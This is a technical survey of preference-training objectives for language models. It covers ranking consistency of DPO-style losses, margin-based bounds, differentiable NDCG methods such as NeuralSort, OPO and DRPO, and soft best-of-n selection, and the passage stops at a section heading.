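When majority preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, every order contradicts at least one majority. Finding the order with the fewest contradictions is NP-hard when there are many responses. So unless P = NP, no loss that computers can minimize efficiently is consistent for all possible preferences.

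Duchi and colleagues propose a loss that is linear in the score differences, plus a penalty that stops the scores from growing without limit. Its minimum ranks each response by its wins minus its losses. In the example these totals are 0.51, −0.24 and −0.27, so the order is right. The method is consistent only when the totals agree with the pairwise majorities. In their 2012 paper, they instead combine many people's judgments before fitting scores, which makes consistent convex losses possible for some goals, but not all. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2012) proved that no convex loss is consistent for average precision or expected reciprocal rank, two common measures of search quality. Dropping convexity also has a drawback. Usunier and Calauzènes show in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* that when simple regression is not consistent for a goal, any consistent surrogate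 has local minima for some data.

These failures cannot occur if preferences follow Bradley–Terry and the model can represent the underlying rewards. The true rewards then minimize the logistic loss on every pair at once, so how often people compared each pair does not matter, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. This also rules out the earlier example in which uneven comparison counts led DPO to rank the best response last. The three-response construction above violates Bradley–Terry, under which 1 should always beat 3 if 1 always beats 2 and 2 always beats 3.

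### Models that can represent only some rankings

A real reward model may be unable to represent the true rewards, in which case minimizing the loss may not give the best ranking the model can achieve. Suppose a model scores a response only by its length in hundreds of words, multiplied by a weight w. In two preference pairs the preferred response is 100 words longer, and in a third it is 500 words shorter. Any positive w orders two of the three pairs correctly. But the logistic loss is lowest at w = −0.25, which orders only the third pair correctly, so the ranking error is twice the lowest this model can achieve.

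To cover such cases, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, introduced guarantees for a specific set H of scoring functions. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, apply them to preference training in the form

excess ranking error + M ≤ Γ(excess loss + M_Φ).

Both excesses are relative to the best function in H, and Γ is increasing and should satisfy Γ(0) = 0. M and M_Φ are the minimizability gaps for the ranking error and the loss. Each measures how much lower the average would be if the model could use a different function from H for every pair. In the length example, a suitable w could fit any one pair perfectly, so M_Φ equals the minimum loss of 0.63. The bound then guarantees little, even though the excess loss is zero.

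#### A negative result for neural networks

Mohri and Zhong argue that for neural networks no bound of this kind is useful with the standard losses. Their proof extends a result by Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates*, and makes three assumptions:

- For any pair, some function in H gives the right order.
- H includes the function that scores every response zero.
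- For any ε above zero, there are two responses to some prompt that no function in H can separate by ε or more. The paper calls this equicontinuity.

In the proof, all the data concern one such inseparable pair, always with the same label. With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, no function in H has a logistic loss below 0.688. The zero function has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 higher. It ties the two responses, which the paper counts as an error, so its ranking error is 100%, although another function in H has a ranking error of zero. As ε shrinks, the excess loss approaches zero while the ranking error stays at 100%. The result does not depend on the tie, because a function that prefers the wrong response by just under 0.01 has an excess loss below 0.01.

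The theorem does not support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that ranking error can stay high even when the loss falls to zero, because it concerns the excess over the best achievable loss. Every tied or misordered pair has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.693, so the ranking error cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. A reward model with an average loss of 0.07 misorders at most about 10% of pairs.

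It is also doubtful that language models satisfy the equicontinuity assumption. Mohri and Zhong infer it from the continuity of neural networks, but equicontinuity requires a single limit on how sharply scores can change that holds for every function in H. If training can scale up a model's scores without limit, the gap between any two answers the model orders correctly can become arbitrarily large. The assumption is more plausible if the scores are bounded, for example by limiting the weights. The pairs the model cannot separate are then likely to be near-duplicates. Their order often matters little, but it can matter when, for example, two answers differ only in one digit of a drug dose.

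### What a margin adds

Mohri and Zhong exclude inseparable pairs by requiring every function in H to separate the scores of any two responses by at least γ. H must also include functions that separate them by exactly γ in either direction. A misordered pair is then wrong by at least γ, while some other function gets it right by γ. If a share η of people, more than half, prefer one response, misordering the pair adds 2η − 1 to the ranking error. It adds at least (2η − 1) · [Φ(−γ) − Φ(γ)] to the loss, where Φ(u) is the loss for a lead of u. For the logistic loss, Φ(u) = log(1 + e^(−βu)), and the difference in brackets is exactly βγ. When the minimizability gaps are zero, this gives

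excess ranking error ≤ excess loss / (βγ).

With β = 0.1 and γ = 10, the constant 1/(βγ) is 1, so an excess loss of 0.02 allows at most 2 percentage points of excess ranking error. Lowering γ to 0.5 raises the constant to 20, so the same excess loss allows up to 40 points. For an excess loss above 0.05, the bound exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing. The constant grows without limit as β or γ approaches zero.

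Raising β makes the constant in the bound smaller but does not by itself improve the ranking. Suppose the labels are unanimous, 10% of pairs are wrong by exactly γ, and the rest are right by γ. The excess loss is then 0.1 · βγ, and the bound gives 10% for every β, because a larger β increases the excess loss by the same factor as it reduces the constant.

Continuous models generally cannot meet the margin condition. If a model prefers response A for one prompt and response B for another, and the prompt can vary continuously between the two, the score difference must pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that this leaves only models with fixed preferences and models with jumps, such as decision trees.

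They also prove that, for a finite set of pairs with unanimous, non-contradictory labels, driving the loss to zero produces a perfect order if the model can order every pair correctly and scale up its scores. A single misordered pair among n keeps the average loss at or above 0.693/n, so the loss value alone guarantees a perfect order only when it is below that threshold. For the roughly 61,000 training pairs in UltraFeedback, the threshold is about 0.00001.

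Another option is to let the model abstain from ranking two inputs that are too similar, at a fixed penalty. *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) shows that this restores a useful bound. In the paper's test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, abstaining reduced the loss only from 8.33% to 8.25% at the best setting, and often made it much worse.

#### Putting the margin in the loss

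Because a hard margin is impractical, Mohri and Zhong subtract γ from the score difference inside the loss. A correctly ordered pair still has a substantial loss if its scores differ by less than γ. The resulting bound has an extra term, the approximation gap, for margins that the model cannot reach.

Adding a margin does not solve the inseparable-pair problem. For the pair with ε = 0.01, a margin of 2 makes the approximation gap about 0.996, so the bound allows a ranking error that high even with no excess loss. The derivation also works with γ = 0, which gives the ordinary loss, so the paper does not prove its claim that a margin is necessary. The new bound is useful only if the model can reach the margin, and in that case the ordinary loss has a similar guarantee.

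The proposed method, Structure-Aware DPO (SA-DPO), requires larger margins for responses that differ more in meaning. Its loss for a pair is

−log σ(m − λΔ),

where m is DPO's margin, Δ is the distance between the two responses, and λ sets the scale (the paper writes it as τ). In the main experiments, Δ is one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' text embeddings. Edit distance may be a better choice for code, and the score gap from a trusted reward model is another option.

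One experiment used 100 pairs of nearly identical responses. DPO's loss stalled at 0.170, with a margin of about 1.70, while SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003 and a margin of about 6.32. Mohri and Zhong attribute the lower loss to SA-DPO's smaller margin requirement for similar responses. But standard DPO has no margin requirement, and subtracting λΔ, as SA-DPO does, can only raise the loss of a given model. Although SA-DPO was designed to avoid separating near-identical responses widely, it reached the lower loss by separating them more widely than DPO did.

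The results on ordinary preference data are better. The table shows ranking accuracy for Llama-3-8B trained on 20,000 UltraFeedback examples, averaged over five runs. SimPO is a 2024 method that drops the reference model and uses a fixed margin.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less similar half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| More similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

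These figures probably come from ranking responses by implicit reward, as in the theory. That would help explain why DPO scores so far above the 55.9% that Yuan and colleagues measured using a policy's own probabilities. On a second model and dataset, SA-DPO scored about two points higher than DPO. A judge model also preferred SA-DPO's responses to DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons on 200 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 65%.

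The experiments do not isolate the benefit of varying the margin. SA-DPO and SimPO had the same average margin, but SimPO has no reference model. DPO with a fixed margin equal to that average would have been a better comparison.

Mohri and Zhong also predict that when a model's score differences are limited, losses that rise more steeply for misordered pairs work better. With a target margin of 1 and a small set of trainable parameters, the logistic loss reached 71.6% ranking accuracy on Anthropic's preference data, a squared loss 94.5% and a cubic loss 99.7%. Human labels are too noisy for 99.7% to be plausible on new pairs, so these figures are probably accuracies on the training data.

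### Why a lower loss can mean a lower win rate

Because a correct ranking does not ensure good responses, Zhang and Ranganath judge training objectives by the win rate and define two properties. An objective has win-rate consistency if its optimum has the highest possible win rate. It has win-rate correspondence if every improvement in the objective raises the win rate. The win rate itself, used as the objective, has both properties.

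Under Bradley–Terry and without a KL penalty, maximizing the average reward, the win rate, or the average of any strictly increasing function of the preference probability puts all the policy's probability on the highest-reward responses. That policy has the highest possible win rate against every competitor. With a KL penalty, the optimum depends on which function the objective averages. RLHF averages the log-odds of winning, which under Bradley–Terry equal the difference in reward, and DPO aims at the same optimal policy.

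Fine-tuning only on preferred responses does not lead to the unpenalized optimum. Suppose a model writes responses A and B equally often, and people always prefer A. If we sample pairs from this model, the preferred response is A in 75% of them, including pairs of identical responses. The fine-tuned model therefore writes A 75% of the time. Counting ties as half a win, it beats the original 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for a model that always writes A.

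DPO lacks win-rate correspondence, partly because it trains on a fixed set of responses. In Zhang and Ranganath's counterexample, people prefer response a to b and strongly prefer both to c. The reference model writes only a and b, so the dataset contains no comparisons with c. For example, suppose the reference writes a 60% of the time and b 40%, people choose a over b 90% of the time, and they choose b over c 99% of the time. A policy that writes a 9.3% of the time, b 0.7% and c 90% reduces the DPO loss at β = 1 from 0.693 to 0.325, the lowest possible with these labels. Yet its win rate against the reference is only about 7%.

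The loss does not depend on how much probability the policy assigns to c, so DPO shares RLHF's optimum only if the comparisons cover the responses the policy might generate. Sampling the data from the reference model does not ensure this coverage, because the policy changes during training.

Collecting fresh comparisons throughout training would keep the data matched to the policy, but a lower loss could still come with a lower win rate. Zhang and Ranganath give an example in which people strongly prefer a to b and slightly prefer b to c, and the reference policy generates them 10%, 50% and 40% of the time. One policy generates them 10%, 60% and 30% of the time, and another 80%, 0.1% and 19.9%. Recalculated from these probabilities, the DPO losses are 0.69 and 0.86, and the win rates against the reference are 51% and 78%. (The paper prints different values but reaches the same conclusion.)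 The second policy generates the best response far more often, but its loss is higher because it reduces b's probability by a much larger factor than c's, even though people slightly prefer b. In another of their examples, the policy with the lower loss has both a slightly lower win rate and a slightly larger KL divergence from the reference.

### Finite data, early stopping and non-convex training

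The consistency guarantees apply to excess loss, which is the expected loss over the whole distribution of comparisons minus the lowest achievable value. A developer sees only the average loss on a sample and usually does not know that minimum. If 75% of people agree on every pair, the minimum is 0.562, and a loss of 0.60 is only 0.04 above it. If 90% agree, the minimum is 0.325, and the same loss is 0.275 above it. With a constant of 1, the margin-based bound would allow 4 percentage points of excess ranking error in the first case and 28 in the second. A developer cannot tell which case applies from a dataset with one label per pair.

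Developers also tend to stop preference training long before the training loss reaches its minimum, so a theorem about the minimum has little bearing on the model they keep. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia run, for example, most of the initially misordered pairs were still misordered when the validation loss was lowest. Zhang and Ranganath suggest that the weak link between DPO loss and win rate also helps explain why very early stopping can work well. They recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate rather than by loss.

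The logistic loss is convex in the scores but not in a neural network's parameters, so gradient descent may never find H's best function. Experiments by Zhang and Ranganath suggest that this optimization failure can matter more than the choice of objective. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets, using the same judge model to relabel the preferences and measure the final win rates. RLHF fell well short of the win rates that its theoretical optimum implied.

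Replacing the learned reward model with the judge itself did not help, though it should have. On Anthropic's data, the win rate against the starting model was 42% to 55% with the judge, depending on β, and 55% to 70% with the learned reward model. Across all the versions of win-rate optimization they tested, a lower training loss was associated with a higher win rate, while the choice of β, preference model or averaged function had no clear effect. They judge RLHF to have the strongest theoretical properties, followed by DPO and then fine-tuning on preferred responses, but rank the three in the reverse order for ease of optimization.

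## Ranked lists: soft sorting and differentiable NDCG

Preference data often ranks several responses to one prompt. *LiPO* (2024), which treats alignment as a ranking problem, notes that ranked lists yield more judgments for each reading of the prompt. The usual measure of ranking quality in search is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). NDCG changes only when two responses swap places, so it has no useful gradient. Several alignment methods from 2024 therefore replaced sorting with a smooth operation. A model can raise the resulting surrogate without changing the order of any responses. In experiments with these methods, training on more responses per prompt helped more than approximating NDCG closely.

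### How NDCG scores a list

Each response has a label for its quality, here between 0 and 1, and the model gives it a score. Sorting by score puts each response in a position j, counted from the top, and

DCG = Σ_j (2^(label at position j) − 1) / log2(j + 1).

NDCG divides each response's gain by a number that grows with its position (1 in first, 1.58 in second, 2 in third), so the top positions count most. It then adds up the results and divides by the highest total that any order could reach.

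Suppose three responses have labels 1, 0.5 and 0, so their gains are 1, 0.41 and 0. The best possible total is 1 + 0.41/1.58, or 1.26.

| Labels in the model's order, from the top | NDCG |
|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.83 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.60 |

Swapping the top two items lowers NDCG by 0.17, four times as much as swapping the bottom two. A complete reversal still scores 0.60, so an NDCG of 0.8 on a short list is not a good result.

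In alignment training, the score is usually DPO's implicit reward, so a policy with an NDCG of 1 can still assign a higher probability to a worse response than to a better one.

### NeuralSort

Sorting is the same as multiplying by a permutation matrix, which has a row for each position, a column for each response, and a 1 wherever a response takes a position. *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations* (2019) introduced NeuralSort, which replaces the ones and zeros with weights. For n responses with scores s_1 to s_n, row i is a softmax over the values

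[(n + 1 − 2i) · s_j − Σ_k |s_j − s_k|] / τ.

The first term favors high scores in the early rows and low scores in the late ones. The second term subtracts each score's total distance from the others, which puts central scores in the middle rows.

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the total distances are 3, 2 and 3. In row 1 the multiplier is 2, so at τ = 1 the values are 4 − 3 = 1, 2 − 2 = 0 and 0 − 3 = −3. The softmax turns these into 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The full matrix is as follows.

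| | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Position 2 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Position 3 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Column sum | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.95 |

The largest weight in each row falls in a different column, so the matrix still shows the hard order. As τ approaches zero, the matrix converges to the exact permutation matrix.

Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski (2021), in *NeuralNDCG*, used this matrix to build a smooth version of NDCG. They multiplied the matrix by the gains, which gave each position a weighted average of all the gains, and then applied the usual discounts.

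### Why the columns must also sum to 1

Every row of the matrix sums to 1, but the columns may not. In the example, the middle response's gain counts 1.11 times, and the other two count 0.95 times each. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski correct this with Sinkhorn scaling, which divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats until every row and column sums to 1. The rows then become about (0.75, 0.23, 0.01), (0.23, 0.53, 0.23) and (0.01, 0.23, 0.75).

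Without scaling, the surrogate can be higher for a worse order. Suppose only one of three responses is good (labels 1, 0 and 0), and the scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. At τ = 1, the unscaled surrogate is 0.72 if the good response has the top score and 0.75 if it has the middle one, although the true NDCG is 1 in the first case and 0.63 in the second. With scaling, the values are 0.74 and 0.71.

The gradient can also point the wrong way. If the good response ties with the two poor ones, the surrogate is 0.71. Raising the good response's score by 0.5 puts it first, but the unscaled surrogate falls to 0.65, while the scaled one rises to 0.82. The problem is worse in longer lists. With one good response among eight, a lead of 0.5 lowers the unscaled surrogate from 0.49 to 0.26, and the lead must reach about 1.9 before the surrogate returns to 0.49. Preference training starts from such a tie, because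 every implicit reward is zero at the start.

*SoftSort* (2020), which proposes a simpler relaxation of sorting, also leaves the columns unscaled and calls their sums "not central to soft sorting". Ignoring the sums is reasonable when only the order matters, but not when the weights multiply gains, as they do in NDCG.

### Soft ranks and soft swaps

ApproxNDCG, a method from 2010, leaves the gains alone and softens the positions. The soft position of response j is

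1 + Σ_{i≠j} σ((s_i − s_j)/τ),

which counts the responses ahead of it with a sigmoid in place of a step. For scores of 2, 1 and 0 at τ = 1, the soft positions are 1.39, 2.00 and 2.61. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski point out two weaknesses. The sigmoid's gradient can vanish, and counting only the top few positions requires a second approximation. With NeuralSort, one can simply drop the later rows.

A sorting network compares fixed pairs of positions in a fixed sequence and swaps any pair that is out of order. For three items, it can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The relaxed version replaces each swap with a mixture of the two values. For values a and b, with v = σ((a − b)/τ), the larger output is v·a + (1 − v)·b and the smaller is (1 − v)·a + v·b. At τ = 1, the values 2 and 1 become 1.73 and 1.27. Each row and column of a swap matrix sums to 1. *Monotonic Differentiable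 Sorting Networks* (2022) shows that the same is true of the whole network's matrix, so it needs no Sinkhorn scaling.

The logistic sigmoid causes a different problem here, because raising the larger of two values can lower the smaller output. For the values x and 0, the smaller output is 0.27 when x is 1 but 0.24 when x is 2. *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022) warns that this produces gradients with the opposite sign. To avoid this, the sigmoid's slope must fall off no faster than 1/x², but the logistic curve's slope falls off exponentially.

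### Raising the surrogate without reordering anything

All three relaxations depend only on the scores divided by τ, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ. The table again uses the responses with labels 1, 0.5 and 0, and applies scaled NeuralSort at τ = 1.

| Scores of the responses labeled 1, 0.5 and 0 | NDCG | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Almost equal, in the right order | 1.00 | 0.80 |
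| 2, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Almost equal, in reverse order | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A model can raise the NDCG surrogate without changing its ranking. Spreading the scores apart can raise it from 0.80 to 0.98 when the order is correct, and drawing them together can raise it from 0.65 to 0.80 when the order is reversed. The surrogate can also be higher for a worse ranking. It is close to 0.83 for a model that puts the best response second and separates its scores widely, which is higher than for a model with a perfect order and tiny gaps between scores.

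The surrogate cannot exceed 1, so spreading the scores helps less as they move apart. The bound also prevents any single list from dominating the average, whereas a badly misordered pair can do so with the logistic loss. A developer can detect score spreading by computing the exact NDCG from the same scores. If the surrogate rises while NDCG stays flat, the model is only changing the gaps between scores.

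### Evidence from web search

Search is the best case for a relaxed NDCG, because users see the results in order. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski trained ranking models on two search datasets with lists of up to 240 results. On the Web30K dataset, their best surrogate reached an NDCG of 51.56% for the top five results, about one point above plain regression on the labels (50.51%). ApproxNDCG reached 49.07%.

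LambdaRank, an older method that never relaxes the sort, did equally well, scoring 51.55. It applies a logistic loss to each pair and multiplies it by the change in true NDCG that swapping the two would cause. In the three-response example, the top pair would have a weight of 0.17 and the bottom pair 0.04. LiPO brought this weighting to language models (*Follow the Winners*, 2026).

NeuralNDCG worked poorly with unbounded scores, so Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski used a tanh function to keep them between −1 and 1. They then tried temperatures from 0.01 to 100 and found none better than τ = 1, which is surprisingly high for scores in that range. If 240 scores are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, NeuralSort at τ = 1 gives substantial weight to about 11 results on either side of the correct one. A very blurred sort therefore did at least as well as the sharper ones they tried, even though the goal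 was NDCG itself. They chose τ on the test set, which could slightly inflate the results for both relaxed metrics.

### Ordinal Preference Optimization

*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) applied NeuralNDCG to language models, using DPO's implicit rewards as the scores. The revised version, *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2025), renamed the method. Below, the older name, OPO, refers to both versions.

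For each prompt, they combined four responses from UltraFeedback with five from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and scored all nine with a reward model. They kept the two best, the two worst and four of the rest. The main experiments trained Qwen2-0.5B on about 60,000 of these lists. A separate preference model then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 1,968 test prompts. The table gives the trained model's win rates at three values of β, with τ fixed at 1 for OPO.

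| Training loss | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst response | 55.59% | 60.75% | 58.97% |
| DPO, all pairs | 61.18% | 63.82% | 56.12% |
| LambdaRank | 54.52% | 62.30% | 57.72% |
| ApproxNDCG | 55.56% | 61.46% | 58.71% |
| OPO | 59.58% | 64.25% | 58.41% |

At β = 0.1, training DPO on all pairs instead of one adds 3.1 percentage points. Replacing all-pairs DPO with OPO adds only 0.4, which is less than the standard error of about one point for a test of this size. On larger models with the same judge, all-pairs DPO was slightly ahead on Mistral-7B (85.3% against 85.0%), and OPO was ahead on Llama-3.1-8B (74.3% against 73.0%). OPO had a clearer lead on AlpacaEval, where it beat all-pairs DPO by 4.4 points on Qwen and 4.8 on Mistral.

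The revised paper adds a human evaluation, in which raters preferred OPO's answers to DPO's 55% of the time and to LiPO's 54% of the time. The evaluation covered 300 pairs across three matchups, or about 100 pairs each, so these results are compatible with no difference.

The exact form of NDCG also seems to matter little. Using the label as the gain, instead of 2^label − 1, gave a win rate of 63.49%, and three other discount functions gave win rates between 62.47% and 63.16%.

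#### The effect of removing Sinkhorn scaling

By contrast, removing Sinkhorn scaling reduced the win rate from 64.25% to 57.32%, below that of DPO trained on a single pair. At β = 0.05, the drop was almost as large, from 63.92% to 57.49%. Zhao and colleagues explain that without the scaling, some gains contribute disproportionately to the surrogate.

The distortion looks negligible in their illustration, where column sums lie between 0.99 and 1.02, because the scores of 9, 1, 5 and 2 are far apart relative to τ. It is much larger in the list of eight described earlier, where one good response leads seven tied ones by 0.5 and its column sums to only 0.32. OPO's lists of eight all start tied, so the reversed gradient near ties is a likely cause of the drop.

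#### Why a closer approximation did worse

Zhao and colleagues found that win rates tended to fall as the surrogate came closer to true NDCG. OPO's loss depends only on β/τ, because the implicit reward is proportional to β and the loss uses scores only after dividing them by τ. Training at β = 0.5 and τ = 1 is therefore the same as training at β = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, and β = 0.01 with τ = 1 is the same as β = 0.1 with τ = 10. With β fixed at 0.1, the table above thus gives win rates of 58.41% at τ = 0.2, 64.25% at τ = 1 and 59.58% at τ = 10. The win rate falls whether the approximation is made much closer (τ = 0.2) or much looser (τ = 10).

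ApproxNDCG also performs best at an intermediate sharpness. Zhao and colleagues write that its accuracy decreases as the sharpness parameter α (equivalent to 1/τ) increases, but by their formula it should increase.

They offer two explanations for the decline at low τ. One is that a close approximation reproduces NDCG's plateaus, where the gradient is zero and training cannot improve the order. Their plots support part of this, with spiky gradients at low τ and an almost flat curve at τ = 10. But plateaus cannot be the whole explanation, because win rates also fell for losses that have none. DPO, for example, keeps a strong gradient at any β on pairs whose margin has the wrong sign, yet all-pairs DPO's win rate fell 7.7 points between β = 0.1 and β = 0.5, compared with 5.8 for OPO.

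A simpler explanation fits both losses. When β is five times as large, the log ratios need to change only one-fifth as much to lower the loss by the same amount. Training can then have little further effect while the policy is still close to the reference model. Since the judge compares the policy with that same model, a policy that has moved less would probably win less often. Measuring each policy's KL divergence from the reference would test this.

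The other explanation from Zhao and colleagues is that sharp sorting forces apart good responses with nearly equal labels, lowering the probability of some of them. NDCG gives such pairs little weight. If the top two responses have labels of 0.80 and 0.79, swapping them changes DCG by 0.004, compared with 0.37 for labels of 1 and 0. All-pairs DPO ignores the size of the difference, so this problem should affect it more than it affects OPO. All-pairs DPO's larger drop at β = 0.5 is consistent with that, but at β = 0.1 the two methods are nearly level. A direct test would merge the nearly equal labels and repeat the comparison at several temperatures.

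#### Whether it corrects more pairs

The revised paper also reports that OPO corrected more of the reference model's misordered pairs than DPO or LiPO did. This result is the most relevant to the original goal because it concerns the policy's own probabilities. The accompanying proof adds little. It assumes that training on NDCG produces margins that are smaller, more uniform and more likely to be positive than DPO's, which is most of what needs to be proved. It also analyzes exact NDCG, while the experiments optimize the relaxed version.

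### DRPO and the comparison of sorting methods

Direct Ranking Preference Optimization (DRPO), another method from 2024, builds a smooth version of NDCG from a sorting network. The DRPO paper compares this version with other relaxations on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, using lists of eight responses labeled by a reward model. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's answer beat the preferred response in the dataset.

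With Qwen1.5-1.8B, DRPO won 69.08% of comparisons, LiPO 62.95%, all-pairs DPO 56.15% and a NeuralSort baseline 39.94%. DRPO's lead may not come from its sorting network alone, because DRPO also adds a margin to each response's score that depends on the response's position in the ranking. This scoring rule was also tested with three other methods. DPO with two responses per prompt gained only about 3 points on the smaller model and 1 on the larger. The other two methods relax sorting. *PiRank* (2020) applies NeuralSort to ranking metrics, and Fast Soft Sort computes a soft ordering more quickly.

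| Method | 0.5B model, ordinary score | 0.5B model, DRPO's score | 1.8B model, ordinary score | 1.8B model, DRPO's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiRank | 26.08% | 42.35% | 50.71% | 66.56% |
| Fast Soft Sort | 37.58% | 40.69% | 61.90% | 66.14% |
| DRPO | 38.30% | 42.80% | not reported | 69.08% |

The new scoring rule alone raised PiRank by about 16 points on both models. PiRank then came within 0.5 points of DRPO on the smaller model and 2.5 on the larger. Both gaps are smaller than DRPO's reported uncertainty (5.0 and 3.3 points, respectively), so the comparison does not show that soft swaps work better than NeuralSort.

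The scoring rule may also have changed the effective temperature, because it changes the gaps between scores. This could partly explain why PiRank gained so much more than Fast Soft Sort. Separating the two effects would require retuning τ for each combination of method and scoring rule.

Using NDCG did help within DRPO. On the 0.5B model with the ordinary score, training a sorting network to match the correct permutation matrix gave a win rate of 28.97%. Replacing that loss with smooth NDCG raised the win rate to 38.30%. As with OPO, the choice of discount function made little difference, and the four tested gave win rates between 40.4% and 43.4%.

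#### Averaging labels inside the exponent

DRPO's surrogate averages the labels and then computes the gain as 2^(average label) − 1, whereas NeuralNDCG computes each response's gain and then averages the gains. This difference affects the accuracy of DRPO's surrogate. When labels 1 and 0 share a position equally, the gain is 0.5 under NeuralNDCG and 2^0.5 − 1, or about 0.41, under DRPO. The two methods agree once the sort becomes exact.

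Because 2^x is convex, averaging labels before computing gains can only lower the gains. A sorting network preserves the total of the labels, but with this step it no longer preserves the total of the gains. Averaging first also increases the reward for spreading scores. When responses with labels 1, 0.5 and 0 are tied, DRPO's surrogate is 0.70 and NeuralNDCG's is 0.80, so separating scores that are already in the right order can raise DRPO's surrogate more. The error grows with the label scale. For an even mix of labels 4 and 0, the average gain is 7.5, but DRPO's formula gives 3.

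#### NDCG and win rate during training

The DRPO paper also reports correlations between NDCG and win rate across successive checkpoints, at 0.95 for the 0.5B model and 0.84 for the 1.8B model. Ranking accuracy correlated with win rate almost as strongly, at 0.95 and 0.81. These correlations are weak evidence that optimizing NDCG improves responses, because any two measures that rise during training will correlate across its checkpoints. Comparing separate runs that reach different NDCG values would be more informative.

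### Listwise alignment in 2025 and 2026

The OPO and DRPO experiments used models of at most about 8 billion parameters, which newer models have long overtaken. Many later methods for ranked lists avoid relaxing a sort. A common alternative is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response, then of the best one remaining, and so on. The probability of each choice is a softmax over the scores of the responses still available. For three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49.

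This probability is already smooth, so training needs neither a soft permutation matrix nor Sinkhorn scaling. *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*, presented at ICLR 2026, uses it to extend DPO to ranked lists of images and reports better results than pairwise DPO. *Follow the Winners* derives the same likelihood from a probabilistic treatment of control. That derivation also yields a KL penalty toward a reference policy, which standard listwise ranking losses lack.

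Plackett–Luce still gives the model an incentive to spread scores. Doubling the scores in the example to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of the observed order from 0.49 to 0.76 and reduces the loss from 0.72 to 0.27, although the order was already right. If people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and the data contain enough disagreement, the loss is minimized at finite scores. With a single fixed ranking per prompt, as in OPO's data, the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart.

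Some recent losses set a finite target for the gaps. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), which aligns image-generating models, criticizes pairwise logistic losses because they can keep decreasing as margins grow. Its objective gives each sample a target implicit reward based on how the sample compares with the others for the same prompt. Widening the gaps beyond those targets makes the objective worse. The targets depend on the reward model's scores, so they are only as reliable as those scores.

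ListNet, an older ranking loss, has a similar property. It applies a softmax to the labels and another to the model's scores, then penalizes the difference between the two distributions. For labels of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is lowest when the scores are also exactly one apart. *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (2026) trains small reward models with ListNet, LambdaRank and an unweighted pairwise loss, then uses them in reinforcement learning. The ranking loss shapes only the reward model, and the policy learns from that model's scores. The size of the gaps between scores, not only their order, therefore affects how strongly reinforcement learning favors one response over another.

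Recent work still uses soft sorting. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses soft ranks to learn rewards from rated examples of behavior. The method draws one example from each rating class, predicts their total rewards, converts these into soft ranks, and minimizes the squared difference from the ratings. A single draw per class can hinder learning, so each update averages over several draws. NeuralNDCG is also still used for recommendation, where the system's output is a ranked list, for example in *Driving Engagement in Daily Fantasy Sports* (2026).

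## Selecting the best response: when a soft choice beats the hard maximum

A simple way to improve a model's answers is to generate several and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. A soft version usually picks a high-scoring response, but not always the top one. This only loses value if the reward model is accurate, but it does less damage if the reward model overrates a bad response, because the choice follows the scores less closely. In experiments so far, however, generating fewer candidates or correcting the scores has generally worked at least as well as softening the choice.

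### Best-of-n and soft best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from the reference model, scores each one with a reward model, and returns the response with the highest score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a version that draws the same n responses but returns response i with probability

exp(r_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/λ),

where r_i is the learned reward for response i. Here λ is the relaxation temperature. As λ approaches zero, the method approaches best-of-n. At a very high λ it chooses almost evenly, which is the same as taking a single response from the reference model. (Some later papers use λ or β for the inverse of this temperature.) The method always returns a whole response, not a mixture, and it needs no gradient, so the usual reason for a relaxation does not apply.

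Developers also use selection to produce training data. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs and that several groups have trained models to imitate best-of-n in a single draw. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes such selection as common throughout the post-training of frontier models. A model trained this way may learn to repeat selection errors.

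### How one scoring error changes the result

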